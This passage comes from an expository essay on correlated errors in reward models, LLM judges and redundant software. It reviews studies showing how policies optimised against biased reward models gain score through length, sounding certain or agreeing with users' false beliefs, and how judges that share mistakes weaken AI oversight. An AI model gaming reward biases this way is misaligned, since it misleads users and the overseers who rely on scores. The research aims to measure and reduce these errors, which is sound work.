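The same thing can happen with ordinary statistical models. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines policies that use fitted models both to choose decisions and to estimate their benefit. Analysts often regularize such models, for instance by shrinking the weights toward zero to avoid overfitting. Shrinking a weight produces an error proportional to the feature it multiplies. Bastani and colleagues prove that this error can be small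 and stable on historical data but become large under the decisions the model recommends.

They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise expected employment above what random assignment achieves. The usual method still estimated gains of around 60%, comparable to the 22–75% in published studies of refugee matching. Some of the 60% may come from noise in the fitted models rather than feature-driven error. But the estimated gains were stable, so an analyst who took stability as a sign of accuracy would have believed them.

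### Measured length biases

To measure β, researchers need to vary a feature while keeping quality as constant as possible. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this for length in *One Bias After Another*, using five reward models and a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took a correct answer and an incorrect one, both usually under 200 words, and had a language model rewrite the correct one at greater length. The rewrites averaged 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the original correct answer and its longer rewrite above the incorrect answer equally often.

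| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers when they were short, but it strongly rewarded length. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Training a policy on one of these newer models would push it toward answers that are too short, at least on problems like these.

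The bias within a single choice may be smaller than these figures suggest. Fein and colleagues also drew 64 candidate answers to each of a set of open-ended instructions. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged only 0.10 in magnitude. By the earlier formula, length would account for about 1% of the winner's lead, and best-of-64 would change the average length by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That error is minor for best-of-n but could still matter for training, because the policy can keep moving in the same direction.

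A correlation that pools answers to different prompts can mislead here, because it also picks up errors that are the same for every answer to a prompt but differ between prompts. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correction left the four strongest models with a bias against length, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. The correction had mostly removed differences between prompts, which don't affect which answer to a prompt is chosen.

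### Lists, jargon, hedging and agreement

A policy can easily change many features besides length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers exclamation marks, bold type, paragraph breaks and words copied from the question. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses tests for seven superficial qualities, including an assertive tone and appeals to authority.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared biases in reward models and language-model judges with human preferences. The researchers used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, with 100 questions for each of five features, and collected three human judgements per pair. The models chose the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they chose against the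 human majority 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

A strong preference for a feature isn't always an error. People liked the lists too, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of those pairs. Across all five features, though, having more of the feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice. The training data may explain part of this. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained a list, annotators picked that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn this tendency as a general rule and apply it where people would not.

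Expressions of doubt produced some of the largest effects in the study by Fein and colleagues. When the researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers and compared them with incorrect answers stated directly, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A policy trained on these models could therefore get higher scores by sounding certain, whether or not it was right.

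Agreement with the user is another learnable feature. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues scored 64 answers that accepted a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n selection increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The excess weight on agreement therefore varies by prompt, and selection can make answers more truthful on most prompts but less truthful on a large minority.

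### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model can also have a bias that comes from the pretrained language model it is built on rather than from its preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They had the models score one-word answers to 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The pattern reversed for negatively worded questions.

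No one-word answer to such a question is objectively right, so the result does not show which family is in error. But Christian and colleagues also trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on identical data with identical settings, and the difference remained. It narrowed during the first third of training and then levelled off. In further runs, training on about 100,000 or more preference pairs removed most of it. Two other reward models, trained by a different method, still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs. When two models learn from the same preferences and still differ, at least one of them must depart from those preferences.

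### Removing one feature can move another

If developers know which feature a reward model overweights, they can try to subtract its effect. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated long answers from short ones, and removed it. AllenAI-Llama-8B then chose the long correct answer 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, with almost no change for short answers. The same approach failed to correct the bias toward agreeing with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

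Features are often correlated, so successfully correcting for one can unintentionally change others. If confident answers tend to be short, a penalty on length also makes confident answers more likely. In the normal model, subtracting p points per word changes the average of a second feature z by −p·Cov(x,z)/λ.

Lamparth and colleagues observed such a shift when they trained a small Llama model with penalties on length. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest level, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments). The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to optimization shifting from length to confidence. Shorter answers may also have left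 less room for working out a fact, which would lower accuracy without any bias toward confidence.

An error that is the same for every option leaves the ranking unchanged, and if every pair of errors is equally correlated, a higher correlation at fixed variance reduces selection bias. But an error that depends on a feature of the options changes the ranking, and it can grow for as long as the policy, or the people who design the options, can push that feature further.

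## Why separately built estimators make the same mistakes

Averaging cannot remove an error that all the estimators share, such as a bias toward long answers, and building the estimators separately may not prevent shared errors. Software engineers in the 1970s hoped that separate development would prevent them in programs. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the programs and takes a majority vote. If each program failed on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a vote among three would fail on about 0.03%.

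### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analysed what happens when failures coincide. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. A project draws its programs from this pool at random, each independently of the others. On a given input x, two programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

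P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability that two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice programs fail together more often than that, even if the teams never had any contact.

Suppose θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.5%, of inputs, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the other has a 50% chance of failing too, because the input must be one of the hard 2%.

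Voting doesn't help in this example. On a hard input, there is a 50% chance that at least two of three programs fail, so the vote fails on 1% of all inputs, the same rate as a single program. The same is true of five programs or fifty-one. If θ were 0.6 on the hard inputs, a vote among three programs would fail on 65% of them, compared with 60% for a single program.

The model also applies to scores. The shared error c_i is the average error that estimators built by a given method make on option i, and the private error u_ij is estimator j's difference from that average. Another estimator built by the same method has a new u_ij but the same c_i. In the example, the variance of θ is 0.0049 and the total variance of a program's failures is 0.0099. The correlation r between two programs' failures is the ratio of these variances, about 0.49.

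### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that have to work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or algorithms. If method A fails on input x with probability θ_A(x) and method B with probability θ_B(x), then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance between two methods' failure probabilities can be negative, so programs built by different methods can fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose each method has its own 2% of hard inputs, with θ at 0.5 as before. If the two sets don't overlap, the programs never fail together. If half of each set overlaps, they fail together on 0.25% of inputs. That is half the rate for two programs built by the same method, but still 25 times what independence predicts.

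Mixing methods is fairly safe even when nobody knows where each one fails. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, the two programs in a mixed pair fail together no more often than the average for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. A mixed pair can still fail together more often than two programs built by the better method. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to allocate different methods for certain systems that need only one working program, but they found no simple rule for majority votes among three programs.

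### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence problem. The program had to check 15 mostly geometric conditions on simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

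The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If failures had been independent at these rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Using programs from separate universities gave little protection against shared failures. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two expected under independence.

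Many of the shared faults came from subtle misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. More than one programmer overlooked a possible arrangement when checking whether three points lie on a line. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

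Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and tests may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. In the second case, testing would make programs more reliable but leave their remaining failures more correlated. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already debugged. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, but not that it is useless.

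### Repeating the test with language models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

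That excess is smaller than the students' in relative terms, but the agents' failures were more uniform than that suggests. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In most of the matching pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems. The main cause was an error in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The check requires the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

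Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group's vote. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures each.

The reported figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on a common set of 419 inputs, so θ on those inputs is 18/48, or 0.375. A random group of three includes at least two of the faulty programs 31% of the time, so these inputs would cause an average of 131 failures per group (31% of 419), which is nearly all the failures that remained after voting. Because θ is below one half, a vote among all 48 programs would have been right on these inputs.

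Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three prompt styles, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. For each pair of remaining programs with failures, they counted the tests that both failed and calculated how many standard deviations that count was above the number expected by chance. The average was 2.04. With about ten ordinary tests per problem, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7 between two programs' failures.

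This baseline treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so the correlation includes the effect of varying difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee described. Predictions of the benefit of voting should include this effect because every program faces the same hard tests. A vote among three programs raised the average chance of passing every test from 0.88 to 0.90, and a vote among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were 43% and 44% of those that independent failures would have allowed.

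Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. Programs that fail on different tests may therefore share a mistake.

### What learned estimators have in common

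Separately built language models and reward models often have a lot in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists overlapping training data, common base models, distillation and similar alignment training among the sources of correlated error. The list rests mostly on argument, and the evidence varies from source to source.

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and code, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs had security flaws and the models made broadly the same coding errors. Members of a reward-model ensemble are usually even more closely related, because they start from the same pretrained model. Training each member with a different seed leaves them all with that model's biases, unless the developers also vary the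 pretraining seed.

Preference labels reflect the labellers' biases. If labellers like lists more than users do, every reward model trained on their choices will tend to overrate lists, whatever its architecture. More labels don't remove this bias. Suppose labeller bias and limited data each contribute half the variance of a reward model's error. The correlation r between the errors of two models trained on separate samples of labels is then 0.5. With four times as many labels, the variance from limited data falls to about a quarter and r rises to 0.8. Each model becomes more accurate, but only because it has less of the error that averaging could have reduced.

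Architecture seems to matter less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 openly available models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Sharing an architecture added about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer added about 7. Typical pairs that shared neither still matched about 40% of the time.

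In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of another model, so the new model can copy the old one's mistakes. Two models distilled from the same model may therefore share errors even if rival companies built them. The effect is hard to measure because companies often don't disclose how they trained a model. In a second set of models, Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so distillation is only one possible cause.

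Estimators may also extrapolate in the same way when a policy writes answers unlike those in the preference data. Suppose five reward models each overrate answers by 0.4 to 0.6 points for every 100 words above the average length. They overrate an answer 100 words above average by about half a point, which ordinary noise could hide. If a trained policy writes an answer 500 words above average, all five overrate it by at least 2 points. The correlation between their errors can therefore be much lower when measured on ordinary answers than on the answers a policy writes after training.

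The coding results provide weak support for this. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, Nogueira and colleagues found joint failures 3.39 standard deviations above chance, up from 2.04 on ordinary tests. But this measure grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests, so the extra tests may account for much of the increase.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

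Kim and colleagues' second set contained 71 models, many of them proprietary, and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But if a tempting answer leads most of the models to the same error, someone who trusts the majority is still misled.

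In the third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. Each model's error was its rating minus a human rating, and the errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the models' similarity, because a mistake in the human rating shifts both models' errors in the same direction.

In all three datasets, more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for having the same developer and, where they knew it, the same architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

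κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

For example, suppose two models each answer 70% of ten-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on the same wrong answer 1% of the time, for a total of 50%. If they actually agree 65% of the time, κ is 0.15/0.50, or 0.30. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

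Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two difficult benchmarks and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues leave the cause open. One possibility, based on the arithmetic of preference labels, is that better training may remove each model's own errors faster than errors that come from shared data.

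### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also distort evaluations in which one language model judges another. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key for other models. A wrong answer then counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as an error.

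Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges graded free-form answers without an answer key. They compared the scores nine judges gave 39 models with each model's similarity to the judge. The average correlation was 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Using a judge from another company removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the judge may still share mistakes with the model it grades. If the judges on a panel also share mistakes with one another, the panel has fewer independent votes than members.

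### Whether the capability trend continues

Studies from 2026 confirm that newer models make correlated errors, but not that the correlation keeps rising with capability. The 0.42 average correlation between leading judges from different companies comes from one set of models, so it can't show a trend. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including recent systems such as GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. On average, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance, even when the baseline accounted for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. They adjusted for capability but did not report its effect on the correlation.

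Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had less in common with other models, the opposite of the 2025 trend. The score was 0.80 for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 2.40 for the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2. In the faults the researchers inspected, weaker models often made the same simple errors, such as choosing an algorithm too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided them.

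The results may not conflict. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy and looked at which wrong answer each one favoured, while Nogueira and colleagues recorded only whether a program passed each test. The score Nogueira and colleagues used also can't be high when one program fails a single test and the other fails most of them, so pairs of unequal strength score lower. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, so the direction of the trend among them is unknown.

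### Building for diversity

Using different models reduces the correlation between errors more than varying how one model is used. Nogueira and colleagues put programs in groups of three and compared groups whose members shared a characteristic to groups whose members differed in it. The table shows the gain from voting as a share of the gain that would be possible if the programs' errors were independent.

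| What varies | Same in all three programs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompting style | 41% | 44% |

Some mixtures are much better than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the least correlated pair of models, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five.

Tieman and Markou looked for a way to identify such pairs without testing them on every task. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately. Texts with similar patterns compress better together. They then removed the part of this measure that reflects only which characters the models use. Pairs in the most different group had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs in the most similar group (0.086 compared with 0.167, where 1 is the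 maximum). Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost none of this excess agreement. They did not test whether an ensemble chosen this way makes better decisions.

A developer can also make a single model approach a problem in two different ways, much as Littlewood and Miller proposed for teams. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for translating a plain-language programming task into formal logic. In one of its examples, the same model produced one wrong formula eight times in 30 attempts and the correct one only five times, so choosing the most common answer gives the wrong formula.

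Dai and colleagues' method constructs two artificial languages for each task, with building blocks that prevent the model from copying the structure of a formula from one language into the other. It accepts a translation only if a solver proves that the versions in both languages are equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, the method raised the share of accepted translations that were correct by 12.0% on one benchmark and 42.9% on a harder one. The researchers found that using two languages wasn't enough unless their structures were incompatible. The method leaves some tasks without an answer because it rejects translations that don't match.

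Changing the input can help too. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review, describes an experiment that reran Knight and Leveson's programs on slightly altered versions of inputs that had made them fail. Depending on the fault, the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%. This approach works when a fault affects only isolated inputs. It doesn't help with a reward model that overrates long answers, because the model will also overrate a slightly reworded long answer.

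Diversity also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used separately written programs in several aircraft, but Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. With learned estimators, diversity often lowers accuracy, because a model that makes different mistakes may also make more of them. In the experiments of Nogueira and colleagues, the most reliable combination of two models reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

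## Averaging several estimators: what cancels and what remains

Estimators that share some errors also make others independently, and averaging shrinks the independent ones. How much averaging helps depends on r, the usually positive correlation between estimators' errors on the same option.

### How far the error can fall

Suppose J estimators score the same options, and ignore the constant error for now. Each estimator's error on option i is then c_i + u_ij, with variance σ². The shared error c_i accounts for a fraction r of that variance, and the private error u_ij for the rest. Averaging divides the variance of the private errors by J but does nothing to c_i, so

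variance of the average error = rσ² + (1−r)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + (J−1)r/J).

The same result follows without splitting the errors into two parts. The variance of a sum of J errors is the sum of J variances and J(J−1) covariances. If every variance is σ² and the correlations average r, this sum is Jσ² + J(J−1)rσ², and dividing it by J² gives the formula. The formula therefore holds even if some pairs of estimators are more alike than others.

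As J grows, the variance falls toward rσ² and no further. With r at 0.4, five estimators cut the variance by 48%, and no number of them can cut it by more than 60%. The effective number of estimators,

J/(1 + (J−1)r),

says how many independent estimators would do as well. It is 1.92 for those five, and it can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2.5.

Survey statisticians used this formula first. People in the same village tend to give similar answers, so ten interviews in one village are less informative than ten interviews in ten villages. Lynn and Gabler note that in 1965 Leslie Kish wrote the factor by which clustering increases variance as 1 + (b−1)r, where b is the number of interviews in each cluster and r is the correlation within a cluster. Kish derived it from the variance of a sum, as above, in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (1975). With a correlation of 0.1, ten interviews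 in one village give about as much information as five independent ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a decision maker who consults several sources with correlated errors. They found that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low" and that the value of each additional source can fall quickly.

The effective number also limits accuracy on questions with two possible answers. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work this out for models whose evidence for the right answer is normally distributed across questions. If each model alone is right 84% of the time, nine independent models together would be right 99.9% of the time. If r is 0.4, nine models would be right 93% of the time, and an unlimited number would be right 94% of the time.

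### The effect on a choice

The earlier formulas for selection bias and regret still apply if the variance of the average error replaces the variance of a single estimator's error. In an example with thirty options, the true values and errors each have a standard deviation of 1, the errors are independent across options, and r is 0.4.

| Estimators | Effective number | Selection bias | Regret | Regret if r were 0 |
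|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 2.14 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 2.39 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| No limit | 2.50 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0 |

Five estimators achieve three quarters of the reduction in regret that an unlimited number would. Going from five estimators to 32 removes about a sixth of the remaining regret, whereas it would remove most of it if the errors were independent, as the last column shows.

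### How much error a search can find

Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on the winner's overestimate that doesn't require normal errors. They assume only that the average error on each option has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance v. For normal errors, v can be the variance of the average error given above. If a program draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score, then

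expected overestimate of the winner ≤ a + √(2v·log n),

where a is the constant error and the logarithm is natural.

The proof is short. Write z_i for the average error on option i, without the constant part. The winner's error can't exceed the largest z_i, so it is enough to limit that. For any positive λ, exp(λ·max z) is one of the n terms exp(λz_i), so it is no larger than their sum. The assumption about tails limits the average of each term to exp(λ²v/2), which means that exp(λ·max z) averages at most n·exp(λ²v/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

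E[max z] ≤ (log n)/λ + λv/2.

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2·log n/v), where it equals √(2v·log n). No step requires the errors on different options to be independent.

Regret has a similar limit. The winner w scored at least as high as the truly best option b, and the constant error cancels when their scores are compared, so the regret, μ_b − μ_w, is at most z_w − z_b. The expected gap between the largest and smallest errors is at most twice the earlier limit, so expected regret is at most 2√(2v·log n).

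An ensemble lowers v, and a longer search raises log n. For an unlimited ensemble, v is rσ², and r·log n equals log(n^r), so the limit on its overestimate when it searches n candidates is the same as for one estimator that searches n^r. If r is 0.4 and n is 1,024, n^r is 16. A developer who replaces one estimator with an enormous ensemble and also raises the number of candidates from 16 to 1,024 therefore has about the same limit as before. An ensemble of five estimators searching 1,024 candidates has the same limit as one estimator searching about 37.

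This equivalence is between limits, and actual errors can differ slightly. If the errors are exactly normal and independent across candidates, an unlimited ensemble searching 1,024 candidates is as exposed as one estimator searching about 31. The two choices still aren't equally good, because the best candidate in the larger set is usually better.

The limits are also loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and search length, with 50,000 prompts each. The average overestimate never exceeded 56% of its limit, and the average regret never exceeded 12% of its limit. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how search and correlation trade off than for predicting a loss.

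The limit is also of little use to a developer who trains a policy. It still holds when a search reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors on each new candidate average zero and have the same tails, given everything the search has seen. A policy breaks that condition if it has learned to write long answers for a reward model that overrates them.

### An audit of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured these quantities for existing reward models. In one audit, they combined four models from three families and used a reward model from a fourth family as a stand-in for true quality. Two small language models each wrote up to 32 answers per prompt. The four reward models were equivalent to 1.56 independent ones on one language model's answers and 1.49 on the other's, which implies an r of 0.52 to 0.56.

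These figures depend on the choice of stand-in. As with the human ratings of résumés, the stand-in's own independent errors make r seem too high. Errors it shares with the four models cancel in the comparison, which makes r seem too low.

Using the ensemble instead of one of its members reduced the overestimate of the best of 32 answers from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. Regret fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. Because this compares only one member with one ensemble, some of the improvement may come from adding better members rather than from averaging.

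A second audit avoided both problems. It used school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check exactly, and tested all 31 combinations of five reward models. On 120 test problems, the average of all five models chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. Averaging also reduced the overestimate by 0.107, a much clearer effect, with an interval from 0.080 to 0.139.

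The difficulty of the problems probably explains part of the difference, since only 3% of the language model's answers were correct. On 76 of the 120 problems, all 32 answers were wrong, so no ensemble could have chosen a correct one, but the chosen answer's score could still be too high.

Afrin and Shihab then tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for this task by estimating v from 80 pairs of answers. The estimate was typically 0.017, but such a small sample required a safety margin of 0.61, so the guarantee ruled nothing out. They calculate that a useful margin would require about 100,000 pairs.

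### Nine judges worth about two

Correlated errors also limit how much a panel of language-model judges can add. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, MNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority label.

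The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula, the first five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones, all nine were equivalent to 2.18, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to 2.6. New wording, a different order of labels and more random sampling barely changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

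Kohli also simulated how often a majority vote would be right if the nine judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently. The table compares that prediction with the actual vote, the better of two standard weighted votes, and the best single judge. SNLI is the same task with other sentences. In AlphaNLI the judges pick the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they pick the better of two answers.

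| Task | Independent votes (simulated) | Actual vote | Weighted vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 94.0% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 91.7% | 77.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 96.3% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 99.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

One weighting method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes, and the other uses the judges' known accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the independent vote.

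Some of the measured correlation comes from ambiguous items rather than from anything specific to language models. Kohli applied the same calculation to ten labels per item drawn independently from the human annotators. Those ten labels were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, because people depart from the majority on the same ambiguous items. A panel with no shared misconceptions would therefore still be worth well under nine votes. The simulation of independent votes allows for this by sorting items into three levels of ambiguity, which explains 7% of the MNLI gap. Using ten levels explains 13% to 34% of the gap across the datasets, and a finer adjustment might explain more.

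A much larger panel does not help. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes on the three sentence tasks. At reproducing how people's labels divide on each item, rather than matching the majority, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. An unlimited number of similar judges would do as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people.

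Choosing the members more carefully may improve a panel's accuracy. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. In every case they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and had more varied errors among its members. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. But each five-judge winner was the best of 3,645 panels, and they measured its accuracy on the same items they had used to choose it, so the gain probably includes some selection bias.

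### When one model beats the vote

In Kohli's table, the best single judge beats the panel on three of the four tasks. This can happen because a plain average gives weak members as much influence as strong ones. Suppose two estimators have a correlation of r, and the errors of the weaker one are k times as large. Their average is worse than the better one alone if

k² + 2rk > 3.

If two estimators have independent errors, an equal-weight average is less accurate than the stronger estimator alone only when the weaker one's errors are more than 1.73 times as large. This threshold falls to 1.38 when the errors have a correlation of r = 0.4, and to 1.11 when r = 0.8.

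*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Whether voting helps depends on the alternative. Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. The models averaged about 75%, so the vote was nearly 10 points better than a model picked at random. Someone who knows which model is best should use that model, but identifying it requires questions with known answers. The best model's score of 90.5% is probably a little too high because it is the highest of 15 noisy scores, though sampling error on 305 questions is too small to explain its six-point lead over the vote.

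They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

### Panels that improved on a single judge

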